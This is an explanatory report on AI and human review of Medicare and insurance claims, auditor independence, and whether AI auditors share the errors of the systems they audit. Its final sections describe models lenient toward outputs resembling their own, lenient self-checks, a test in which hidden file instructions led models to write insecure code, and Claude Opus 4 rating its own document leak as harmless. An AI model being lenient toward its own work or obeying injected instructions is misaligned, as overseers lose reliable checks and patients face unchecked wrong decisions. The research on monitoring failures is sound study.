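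In 2024, Medicare spent an average of about $21,200 each time a patient received a skin substitute (a material for covering wounds). A contractor paid 10 to 20% of the spending it averts would earn between $2,120 and $4,240 for averting one of those payments, far more than it costs to have a clinician read the file. The clinician who is supposed to restrain the software therefore works for a company that loses this fee when she approves a request.

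CMS has tried to offset this incentive by promising to audit the contractors for inappropriate denials and hold them to a measure of accuracy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a nonprofit, sued CMS and obtained records that describe how low scores for quality affect a contractor's payment rate. How well this works depends on how CMS decides that a denial was inaccurate. In June 2026, members of Congress were still asking when CMS would publish its first audit.

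#### The programme's defence

CMS has a reasonable case for reviewing these services. KFF's analysis, as Financial Express reports it, found that they cost traditional Medicare $12.3 billion in 2024 and that skin substitutes made up 83% of this. Spending per skin substitute service had risen more than ninefold since 2019, and patients' needs probably didn't grow that fast. CMS also says the trial doesn't change what Medicare covers, so a patient who qualified for an injection in 2025 still qualifies.

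Virtix Health's *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* argues that Medicare cannot last long term without reducing inappropriate care. The company also says it has focused on making prior authorization "faster, clearer". When Howie asked about hospitals' complaints, Virtix acknowledged difficulties in the first months and called them a normal part of a pilot.

#### Early results

The low approval rate in Washington has attracted the most attention. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI* reports that one contractor there approved only 47% of the requests it decided through March 30. Records obtained by EFF are consistent with this figure, showing that Virtix denied more requests than it approved in the first three months. Virtix and one other contractor together denied more than 20,000 requests.

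For comparison, Medicare Advantage insurers denied about 8% of prior authorization requests in 2024. But CMS picked the WISeR services because it suspected waste, so even a perfect reviewer would probably deny a larger share of requests. Some early denials may also have happened because providers who had never needed approval before left out paperwork. The 47% figure is a good reason to investigate Virtix, but it doesn't show what share of the company's denials were wrong.

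Neprash and Barnett, researchers at the University of Minnesota and Brown University, measured the trial's effect on care by comparing use of the services in the six states with use elsewhere in the country, in the two years before the trial and the six months after it began. Steroid injections into the spine fell by 15.0% relative to the other states, and the remaining services fell by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Use of services that didn't need approval did not change significantly, so the new requirement probably caused the fall, as TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* notes.

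The researchers could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Volume would fall whether the contractor refused only useless injections or refused at random. Providers may also have stopped requesting approval because the process was a nuisance, and some of the care may have been delivered after June.

There is better evidence that patients waited longer. University of Washington Medicine told the state hospital association that authorizations at its four hospitals used to take one to three days and now took 15 to 20. CMS has cited a turnaround of one to about three days, and both could be correct. In a letter published by Rep. DelBene's office (2026), members of Congress suggest that CMS stops counting when the contractor decides, although the doctor must still wait for a tracking number before submitting the claim. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes a Washington veteran,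 Michael Edgerly, who could not walk because of back pain. A contractor took three weeks to deny his injection, and he needed another four weeks to get it approved.

Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reports that CMS has required Virtix to submit a plan to correct its failure to decide within 72 hours. In the trial's first three months, CMS sent requests for information or corrective plans to at least four of the six contractors over delays, technical failures and poor communication with providers. These problems are all easier to measure than whether a denial was right. A contractor could meet the 72-hour deadline by having its clinicians read less of each file.

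In May, the Government Accountability Office agreed with Democratic lawmakers that the trial required congressional review, but Senate Republicans then voted down an attempt to repeal it. TechTarget reports that CMS plans to add more services.

### Whether the reviewer reads the file

Doctors in Washington doubt that trained physicians are reviewing WISeR denials at all. Jeb Shepard of the state medical association told Howie that, in their view, a physician "would never make some of the denials that are being made". This is weak evidence, because doctors often disagree with each other and these doctors want their requests approved, but a requirement for human review has failed before.

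In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims for tests and procedures that weren't on Cigna's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors then signed the denials in batches. Cigna replied that the system was simple sorting software, not AI, and that it didn't deny anyone care because it was used after treatment. A law requiring only a doctor's signature would not have prevented these denials, because a doctor had signed each one.

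The US Department of Labor later sued a large administrator of employers' health plans, alleging that it had denied claims automatically and in bulk without considering each patient's medical need. KFF reports that the case ended in a settlement that included a fund to compensate patients.

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group concerns a different weakness, that reviewers may not be free to disagree with the software. Families of Medicare Advantage patients sued in 2023 over nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. They allege that the company used these estimates to stop paying for care too early, and that it disciplined employees who departed from them. UnitedHealth says the tool guides planning and doesn't decide coverage. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let those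 for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue. KFF listed the suits over such algorithms as still pending in May 2026, so no court has decided whether the central allegation is true.

MACPAC cites a Senate investigation which found that one Medicare Advantage insurer's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, as the insurer introduced automation. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that automation caused the rise.

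#### Automation bias

A conscientious reviewer with enough time can still make mistakes by trusting the software too much, a tendency psychologists call *automation bias*. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%, even though they were looking at the images themselves.

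Reading a mammogram is a different task from deciding a claim, but a study closer to claims had a similar result. Koreff, Baudot and Sutton (2023) found that in health care audits driven by data analysis, auditors without specialist credentials applied their judgement "in deference to technology", as quoted in RACmonitor's *Emerging Legal Defenses Against AI-Assisted Medicare Audits*.

Accountability can reduce the bias. A 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, found that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked the machine's work more and deferred to it less. This gives some support to making someone answer for each denial. But Gaube, Langer and colleagues warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that badly designed oversight gives people the responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it. For example, a reviewer with a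 quota of 60 files an hour will take the blame for errors she had no time to find.

#### The cases a reviewer never sees

Human review of denials also does not catch unnecessary or fraudulent care that the software approves by itself. Laws that require human review only for denials leave this gap because they are meant to protect patients.

The software's sorting may also influence how reviewers judge the cases they do see. A reviewer who knows the software has already approved the easy requests may assume that something is wrong with any file that reaches her. She may also work from a summary the software prepared. If the software overlooked the physiotherapist's letter about the knee patient, and she reads only the summary, she will deny the scan for the same reason the software would have.

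### Why successful appeals don't give the error rate

Critics of AI in health insurance often cite the results of appeals. DelBene and her colleagues cite a 2018 federal finding that Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 75% of appealed denials, and infer that the original denials "were often unfounded". They also cite a 2026 finding of a 95% reversal rate for care after a hospital stay. The UnitedHealth lawsuit alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, because payers or judges reversed about 90% of the denials that patients appealed. The complaint also estimates that only 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals, which would not show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

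The inference fails because people choose which denials to appeal. How much this matters depends on *k*, which is how many times more likely people are to appeal a wrong denial than a correct one. If *r* is the share of appeals that succeed, and appeals always reach the right answer, then the share of all denials that are wrong is *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*) × *k*). The table applies this formula to Medicare Advantage in 2024, when 80.7% of appeals succeeded.

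| A wrong denial, compared with a correct one, is | Share of all denials that are wrong |
|---|---|
| half as likely to lead to an appeal | 89% |
| equally likely | 81% |
| 5 times as likely | 46% |
| 10 times as likely | 29% |
| 30 times as likely | 12% |

The first row is more plausible than it looks, because the sickest patients may have the strongest cases and the least energy to pursue them, and some will die before they can. The formula also assumes that every reversal corrects an error, but some don't.

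For a 2022 report, the inspector general of the US health department instead reviewed a random sample of the prior authorization requests that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had denied during one week in June 2019, and concluded that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. That is much lower than 75%, but the two figures are compatible if wrong denials are about 20 times as likely as correct ones to lead to an appeal. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different years. At 13%, about 530,000 of the 4.1 million denials in 2024 would have been wrong, which is enough to support the critics' argument that a great many patients are going without care they are entitled to.

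### What would show that a reviewer makes a difference

Defenders of AI auditors have a good reply to much of this, which is that a signature after 1.2 seconds is not a check, and an AI auditor that read the whole medical record would be an improvement. They can also argue that if nobody has shown AI review to be adequate, nobody has shown it for a tired doctor with a long queue either. Roche, though a critic of AI audits, makes their argument most bluntly. In RACmonitor he calls human certification of an AI audit a "fiction", because a person who really checked everything the AI had analysed would take so long that using the AI would be pointless.

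Roche's objection is persuasive when an AI system has searched millions of claims for patterns. It is much less persuasive for a single denial, where the reviewer needs only one patient's record and the payer's policy. The two WISeR contractors that denied 20,000 requests in three months would have needed about eight full-time clinicians in total to spend ten minutes on each denial, or 50 to spend an hour on each. A payer that gives its reviewers a few seconds per denial is saving money, and it could choose to give them more time.

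The reply does establish that a rule requiring a human reviewer isn't enough. Payers should have to show that the reviewer improves outcomes. Gaube and colleagues propose a similar test, judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

Payers could start by recording how long reviewers spend on each case and which documents they open. These records could reveal a reviewer who never opened the file, as at Cigna, but not one who read it and deferred to the software anyway. To detect that, a payer has to record what the software recommended before the reviewer saw the case, and how often the reviewer overruled it. In her letter to CMS, DelBene asks for many figures on WISeR, including waiting times, appeals and the reviewers' specialties, but not how often reviewers overrule the software.

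The number of overrulings can also mislead. Suppose software recommends 1,000 denials, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers overrule 50. If the reviewers chose well, they might have corrected 45 wrong denials and approved only five requests they should have denied. If they chose at random, they would have corrected about five and wrongly approved about 45. The overrule rate would be 5% in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, the payer needs the right answers for a sample of the files, for instance from doctors who judge them without seeing the software's recommendation or the reviewer's decision.

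A state insurance examiner could also use the oral examination that Bodkin and colleagues propose. She would pick denials at random from the previous week, call in the doctors who signed them, and ask each to explain the decision from the medical record without help from the software. If the doctors couldn't explain 25% of their denials, checking 17 files would give her a 99% chance of finding at least one unexplained denial. She would need to check 90 files for the same chance if they couldn't explain 5%.

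## The case for outside auditors whom the audited company does not choose

In that example, the examiner picks the denials. If the insurer picked them, it could hand over 17 good ones, and a perfect score would mean nothing. People who want outside auditors think control over the audit matters more than whether a person or a machine reads the files. A company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one, decide what it looks at, keep the report private and hire somebody else next year. Software auditors change little, because the company can buy lenient software or adjust the settings until the objections stop.

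### What "independent" has to mean

In the early 2020s, most proposals for auditing AI left the work to the company itself or to consultants it paid. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares 13 audit systems from other fields, including company accounts, organic food and nursing homes, to draw lessons for AI policy. It covers how each system determines whom and what to audit, how independent the auditors are, which records they can see, what professional standards they must meet, and what happens after the report.

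Raji and colleagues classed ten of the 13 as third-party audits, but in six of those ten the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. In the other four, which include nursing home inspections, a regulator does. If the company also controls the scope and the records, and little happens after the audit, they think it may be "functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit", meaning an audit that a company does on itself. Their example is HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants. It commissioned an outside audit, controlled what the audit covered, handled the publicity, and made people sign a nondisclosure agreement before they could read the report.

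The paper's main model is the oversight of financial audits. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while also earning consulting fees from it, and Enron overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the firms that audit public companies, but those companies still choose and pay their auditors. Raji and colleagues want a similar board for AI that could discipline auditors and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit. They also see significant benefits in having a regulator choose the auditor, or in paying auditors from a central fund.

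Some of the evidence comes from more routine audits. Car owners who can choose where to have their emissions tested tend to choose lenient stations. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were easier on businesses they had inspected before. The evidence for making companies change auditors regularly is mixed, because a new auditor knows less about the company.

### The experiment in Gujarat

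The best test of the idea took place in factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required highly polluting plants to have a yearly audit, in which an auditor visits three times and measures what the plant releases. The plant hires and pays the auditor. Plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the measurements would cost. This happened under rules that looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification over a false report.

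*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment run with the state regulator on 473 plants. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of each auditor's measurements. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The quarter of auditors whose readings were furthest from the repeat measurements earned 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

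The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers repeated measurements at some of those plants too, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of the plants were within the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% were over it.

The auditors mostly invented readings slightly below the limit, which were less likely to attract attention than very low ones. The table gives the share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

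| Who chose and paid the auditor | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Repeat readings just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The plant | 73% | 19% |
| The researchers | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings. The new arrangement, in which researchers assigned the auditors, reduced false reports by about 80%. Some firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned them to, so better auditors volunteering for the new scheme doesn't explain the result.

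The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for those plants, so they had the most to fear from honest reports. But the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The estimated fall in pollution also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

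Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, though they did not randomize it separately. They argue that each change depends on the others. An assigned auditor whom nobody checks can still take a bribe, and an auditor who faces checks but depends on plants for work still benefits from a reputation for leniency. The experiment therefore doesn't show that stopping companies from choosing their auditors is enough by itself. The researchers also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

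### A version for health claims

A state insurance department could assign auditors to insurers at random and pay them from a levy on all insurers. Each auditor would review a random sample of all the insurer's decisions, including approvals, and other doctors would judge a fifth of the files again without seeing the auditor's answers. The auditor could be an AI system, as long as the department chose it and controlled its settings.

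Claims are harder to audit than chimneys because two doctors who read a borderline request for a knee scan may honestly disagree, while two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers. An accuracy bonus would then partly reward an auditor for guessing what a typical doctor would say, including the typical doctor's mistakes. But claims are easier to audit in other ways. An insurer can't go back and improve last month's denials, whereas a plant can run its filters on the day of the audit, and the second doctor would read the same file as the first.

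### UnitedHealth's reviews of itself

In the largest American example in health insurance, the audited company chose its own auditors. UnitedHealth Group published its first outside reviews in December 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Flags Compliance Gaps in Outside Consultant Reviews* (2025) notes that the company commissioned them. In November 2026 it released another, on how its insurance arm, UnitedHealthcare, writes the medical policies that contain its criteria for approving care.

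UnitedHealth hired two consultancies, FTI Consulting and Rubrum Advising. Hemsley's *A message from our CEO* reports that they compared the company's process with outside standards and examined nine policies, all of which met the review's criteria. But Singh's *UnitedHealthcare Policy Assessment Urges Clearer Provider Guidance* reports that the reviewers also found the policies long and dense, and found no formal documentation of how the company vets the experts it consults.

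Reviewing the policies was worthwhile because a bad policy can cause a wrong denial every time someone applies it. But the review excluded individual coverage decisions. It could assess whether requiring physiotherapy before a knee scan was medically sensible, but not whether UnitedHealthcare had overlooked a letter proving that a patient had done the physiotherapy. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*, calls this a key omission for the more than 48 million people in the company's plans. Singh also reports that the reviewers did not assess whether UnitedHealthcare's reviews of the medical literature were complete. This weakens the finding that research supports all nine policies, because the company might have missed research that does not support them.

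An earlier review by FTI came closer to examining the company's decisions, but it relied on 62 audits by outside regulators, covering Medicare, Medicaid and commercial plans. UnitedHealth Group's *Care Services Management Report and Context* says that the Medicaid and commercial plans complied fully with the benchmarks, but gives no matching figure for Medicare, where the company has faced some of its most serious criticism. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) had found that UnitedHealthcare denied 12.6% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in 2022. In a July 2026 letter to the company, the subcommittee wrote that newer data showed the disparities it had uncovered were persisting or getting worse.

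UnitedHealth has paid FTI to test individual cases on a different subject, its HouseCalls programme, which sends clinicians to older members' homes. Critics accuse the programme of producing exaggerated diagnoses that increase what Medicare pays the company. FTI took a random sample of 200 visits, with 494 diagnoses, and checked whether the medical records supported them. UnitedHealth Group puts the share supported at 99%, while Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *External audit of UnitedHealth senior home visits finds most diagnoses supported*, reported almost 97%. These figures imply about five and about 15 unsupported diagnoses respectively, and either result is good for the company.

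FTI could use the same method on denials. If reviewers read 200 randomly chosen denials and judged 13% of them wrong, the true rate would probably be within about five percentage points of that. Patients would learn far more from this than from an assessment of nine policies. The auditors in Gujarat shaded their findings, but there is no need to suspect FTI of doing the same. In its December 2025 reviews, FTI reported that some policy documents were still drafts or showed no sign of review within the past year, according to Healthcare Dive. Freedom 96.9's *UnitedHealth pledges operational changes after external audits* notes that FTI also said it had not evaluated legal compliance. UnitedHealth chose the questions, and even an honest auditor can only answer the ones it was hired to answer.

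### Auditors who earn more by finding fault

An auditor whom the audited company did not choose may still have a reason to get the answer wrong. In a 2025 field study, Akinyele, Baudot and colleagues examined an AI-based tool for auditing health care providers' claims. They found that using it can provoke disputes over whether the claims are legitimate, especially when auditors rely heavily on the algorithm's decisions. They also found that combining such a tool with an incentive-based contract may limit patients' options for care.

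A field study of one tool can show how this happens but not how often. Still, the mechanism is easy to understand, and WISeR, the Medicare trial, has the same weakness. Providers in Washington did not choose Virtix, but Virtix earns more when it prevents more spending. An insurer's auditor paid for every wrong denial it reported would have the opposite incentive, and if the auditor were an AI system, its vendor could earn more by making the software object more often.

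In the second year in Gujarat, auditors earned more when their readings were close to the repeat measurements. Paying auditors for each error they find can still be useful if someone else decides which reported errors are real. An insurer should not have to accept the error count of an auditor paid this way, for the same reason that a patient should not have to accept a denial from a contractor who is paid for each denial.

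### What the law provides

Governments already audit insurers that did not request an audit. In one federal examination of UnitedHealthcare Insurance Company, CMS reviewed about 2,700 claim files and found two violations, which affected three people. The violations concerned cost sharing for preventive care and Covid-19 tests, where the right answer is easier to establish than for medical necessity. CMS ordered the company to search its own records for other people it had wrongly denied and to decide their claims again, so the insurer itself had to determine how widespread the problem was.

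States also examine samples of claims. When the Missouri Department of Insurance examined the same company, it used an NAIC benchmark under which examiners presume that errors reflect a general business practice if they appear in more than 7% of the sampled claims. An insurer that got 2% of its claims wrong would be well below that benchmark. The department also warns that its examiners may have missed violations outside the sample.

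The audits with the most money at stake check for overpayments to insurers, not wrongly refused care. CMS audits Medicare Advantage insurers to check whether it paid them fairly for how sick their members are. On 16 November 2026, it proposed letting those audits recover overpayments from as far back as 2018, and it estimates that roughly $9 billion is at stake for each year of payments, according to ABC Money's *UnitedHealth, Humana, CVS slide on Medicare audit, not ratings* (2026). The government loses money directly when an insurer exaggerates a diagnosis, but not when it wrongly refuses a scan.

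Newer measures written for AI add less than their names suggest. The NAIC has developed an AI evaluation tool, a common set of questions for state examiners to ask insurers, including how they govern their AI and which systems carry high risk. The examiners don't work for the insurers, but the tool mostly gathers descriptions of systems and procedures, so an insurer could answer well without anyone checking its claim denials. Like most state insurance rules, it also doesn't cover health plans that employers fund themselves.

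California's register of AI auditors does not by itself require an insurer or a bank to hire one. Illinois's audit requirement, which begins in 2028, applies to companies that develop the most powerful AI models. A developer could pass that audit while an insurer used the developer's model to deny scans that patients needed, because the errors may come from the insurer's criteria or from a missing document.

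None of these three measures is designed for banks. A bank can have its own internal auditors or a firm it picks carry out the required test of its anti-money-laundering programme, so government examiners are the only auditors it does not choose.

### Cost, staff, access and box-ticking

Honest audits cost more than dishonest ones. The fee in Gujarat was nearly double the 24,000 rupees that plants usually paid, and it came from money raised for the study, so the experiment doesn't show who would pay permanently. Measuring an insurer's error rate on claims costs relatively little. Suppose an auditor reads 1,000 of an insurer's files a year and other doctors re-read 200 of them, at an hour per file and $200 an hour. That comes to $240,000, or 24 cents per claim for an insurer that decides a million claims. Checking every claim would cost far more, but a regulator can find out which insurers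 have a problem from a sample.

Under the same assumptions, auditing all 93 insurers in NAIC's survey would take about 112,000 hours, or the work of 70 full-time reviewers. The country has enough doctors for that, but a department would need reviewers from many specialties, since a cardiologist may be a poor judge of knee scans. People who can work out why an AI system made an error are probably scarcer, and some of them will work for companies that also supply insurers. Public auditors can also miss problems. Raji and colleagues point out that the US government's regular tests of face recognition failed for years to measure differences between demographic groups, until outside researchers drew attention to those differences.

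Insurers can reasonably object to showing strangers patients' records and their own software. But all 13 audit systems that Raji and colleagues surveyed give auditors some access to confidential information, and nursing home inspectors read clinical records. An auditor needs the files, the criteria and the decisions to measure wrong denials, and needs the software only to explain them. Researchers with no legal right of access are in a much weaker position. New York University researchers received a cease-and-desist order when they studied Facebook's advertising.

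Auditors also need access that the company doesn't control. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis that found an accounting firm's inspections had missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. An auditor of claims should therefore sample from the insurer's complete records, choosing decisions made before the insurer knew which month the audit would cover.

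The most serious objection is that audits turn into box-ticking. Raji and colleagues share this worry and cite companies' environmental and social reports, where vague standards let firms obtain a certificate without changing much. Their remedy is to ask a precise question, preferably about a requirement already in law. For example, the health department's inspector general asked whether denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules and found that 13% did. An auditor who asked whether an insurer used AI "responsibly" would probably get a description of the insurer's committees instead of a usable figure.

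The drawback of a precise standard is that companies and their auditors will aim to just meet it. In Gujarat, pollution readings clustered just below the limit. If regulators set the maximum error rate for claims at 7% and several insurers come in at 6.5%, regulators should be suspicious and have those insurers' files re-read first.

Audits also become a formality when nobody acts on them. Gujarat's regulator could punish the plants, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them. Without such penalties, the dirtiest plants would have had much less reason to clean up, however accurate the readings were. A state that audits insurers' denials would also need to be willing to fine the worst insurers and make them pay for the care they wrongly refused.

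## Do AI auditors make the same mistakes as the systems they audit?

A state insurance department could appoint an AI auditor with no stake in the result and still learn little if the auditor overlooks the same documents as the insurer's own system. Two systems have *correlated errors* when they make errors on the same cases more often than they would by chance. The earlier estimate that an AI auditor would find 19,000 of 20,000 wrong decisions assumed that the two systems' errors were unrelated.

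### How shared errors change an audit

In the earlier example, an insurer decided one million claims, 20,000 of them wrongly, and the AI auditor judged 95% of all decisions correctly. If the auditor's errors are unrelated to the decision system's, it misses 5% of the wrong decisions, or 1,000. It flags the other 19,000 along with 49,000 correct decisions, for a total of 68,000.

If the auditor is just as accurate overall but misjudges 40% of the cases the decision system got wrong, it misses 8,000 wrong decisions and finds 12,000. At 95% accuracy, it makes 50,000 mistakes in a million decisions. Since 8,000 of those are now misses, only 42,000 are false alarms, and the auditor flags 54,000 claims in all.

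The worse audit therefore reports fewer errors. If people review every flagged claim correctly, the insurer will count 12,000 errors and estimate its error rate at 1.2%, when the true rate is 2%. With the better auditor, it would estimate 1.9%. The worse auditor also flags 14,000 fewer claims for review, and it agrees with the decision system on 94.6% of claims instead of 93.2%. A manager who compared the two products on cost and agreement would probably buy the worse one.

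The table keeps the auditor's overall accuracy at 95% and changes only how many of the decision system's errors it shares.

| Share of the system's errors that the auditor also gets wrong | Wrong decisions missed | False alarms | Claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (unrelated errors) | 1,000 | 49,000 | 68,000 |
| 20% | 4,000 | 46,000 | 62,000 |
| 40% | 8,000 | 42,000 | 54,000 |
| 60% | 12,000 | 38,000 | 46,000 |
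| 100% | 20,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |

An auditor that misses 40% of the errors is still worth having, because it finds 30 times as many as people would find by re-reading a random 2% of the files. But its approval is much less reliable. About one in 118 of the claims it passes is wrong, compared with about one in 930 when its errors are unrelated to those of the system it audits.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

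*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten answers to choose from, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

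On the larger leaderboard, models from the same developer agreed about 7 percentage points more often, and a shared architecture added about 8. On the smaller leaderboard, sharing a developer added only 2 points, but two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 points more often. Buying the auditor from a different company may therefore help least when both models are among the best. One pair, from Google and the software company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

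These percentages can't be used directly in the million-claim example. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas the example depends on how often both are wrong. If the only options are to approve or deny, two systems that are both wrong always agree. But some decisions have many possible answers, such as which billing code to pay. If the auditor picks a different wrong code from the decision system, the disagreement sends the claim to a person. The 60% figure suggests that two language models would often pick the same wrong code, so the claim would not reach a person.

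#### A measure of similarity

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that takes account of both things. They call it Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

To get the observed agreement on a question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the results. They then average over all the questions. The expected agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their errors were unrelated:

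expected agreement = *a*₁ × *a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁) × (1 − *a*₂) × *m*

Here *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer, and *m* is the chance that two wrong models would pick the same wrong option at random, which is one third when there are four options. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and a higher value means their mistakes are more alike.

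The claims example has two options, so *m* is 1 and the expected agreement is 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.932. The first auditor agrees with the decision system exactly that often, so its CAPA is 0. The second agrees 94.6% of the time, so its CAPA is 0.014 / 0.068, or about 0.21. In this example, a CAPA of just 0.21 goes with eight times as many misses as a CAPA of 0.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The average correlation between similarity and marks was 0.84, and after controlling for the marked models' accuracy, it was between 0.35 and 0.65 for each judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions the small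 Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. They acknowledge that they had to rely on multiple-choice tests. They also couldn't show that similarity causes the lenient marking, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without making it worse.

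### Results for newer models

Tests of 2024 models are weak evidence about an auditor that an insurer would buy in late 2026. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each model correctly picked the better of two chatbot answers 91 to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. That is close to the claims example, where the second auditor misses eight times as many wrong decisions as the first, so the 40% assumption is not extreme.

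The errors of the three models had an average correlation of 0.56, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Hossain and colleagues use the formula *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation, to calculate how many judges with unrelated errors would provide as much evidence. For these three models, the result is about 1.4. The correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models, so choosing different companies made almost no difference.

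Some of this overlap may come from the answer key. If the key is wrong on a question, every judge that answers correctly appears to make the same mistake. This matters more when the judges are rarely wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that random mistakes in the key hardly changed their results for weaker models, but they accept that systematic mistakes could. Choosing between chatbot answers is also a looser task than applying a payer's written criteria.

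*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar outcome from a different kind of test, in which a panel of nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. The nine votes held about as much information as two independent ones, and the panel did not do meaningfully better than its best member.

One result seems to contradict these. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 on checking whether AI agents' work met a list of requirements. The models' errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks, and one model was noticeably stricter than the others about code. This suggests that leading models are not interchangeable, but an auditor with a low overlap may still miss many errors. If overlap means the errors two models share as a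 proportion of all the errors that either makes, the worse auditor in the claims example has an overlap of 13% with the decision system, yet it misses 40% of the wrong decisions.

*InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six language models on insurance claims. They were right about whether to pay a claim 74 to 80% of the time, well below the 95% accuracy in the worked example. All six did worst on medical claims, at 65 to 74%. This common weakness makes shared errors more likely, but the models could still be wrong about different medical claims, so the results don't show whether they make the same mistakes.

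### When a model checks its own decision

The cheapest way to build an AI auditor is to ask the model that made the decision whether it was right. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) show that this makes the check more lenient, mostly because of the order of the conversation. They tested ten models, up to GPT-5, mainly on writing code and handling email.

In one test, models wrote code and then rated how likely it was to be correct. They rated working code above faulty code in 99% of comparisons when the code appeared in a new conversation, as if a user had supplied it. This fell to 92% when they rated the code in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when they wrote and rated it in a single response. The ratings of faulty code rose the most. In another test, researchers hid instructions in the files to trick models into writing insecure code, and the models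 were five times as likely to approve the result if they had just written it.

Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just sent the document itself. Telling a model that it had written the code usually changed its rating by less than half a point out of 10. Giving models more time to reason did not reliably help.

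Testing could easily miss this leniency. Models that rated another model's stored code were right in 99% of comparisons in every format. A payer that tested its auditor on a fixed set of old decisions could therefore get an excellent score, then use the auditor in a way that makes it lenient toward new ones. Khullar and colleagues note that the effect resembles collusion but doesn't require the model to intend it.

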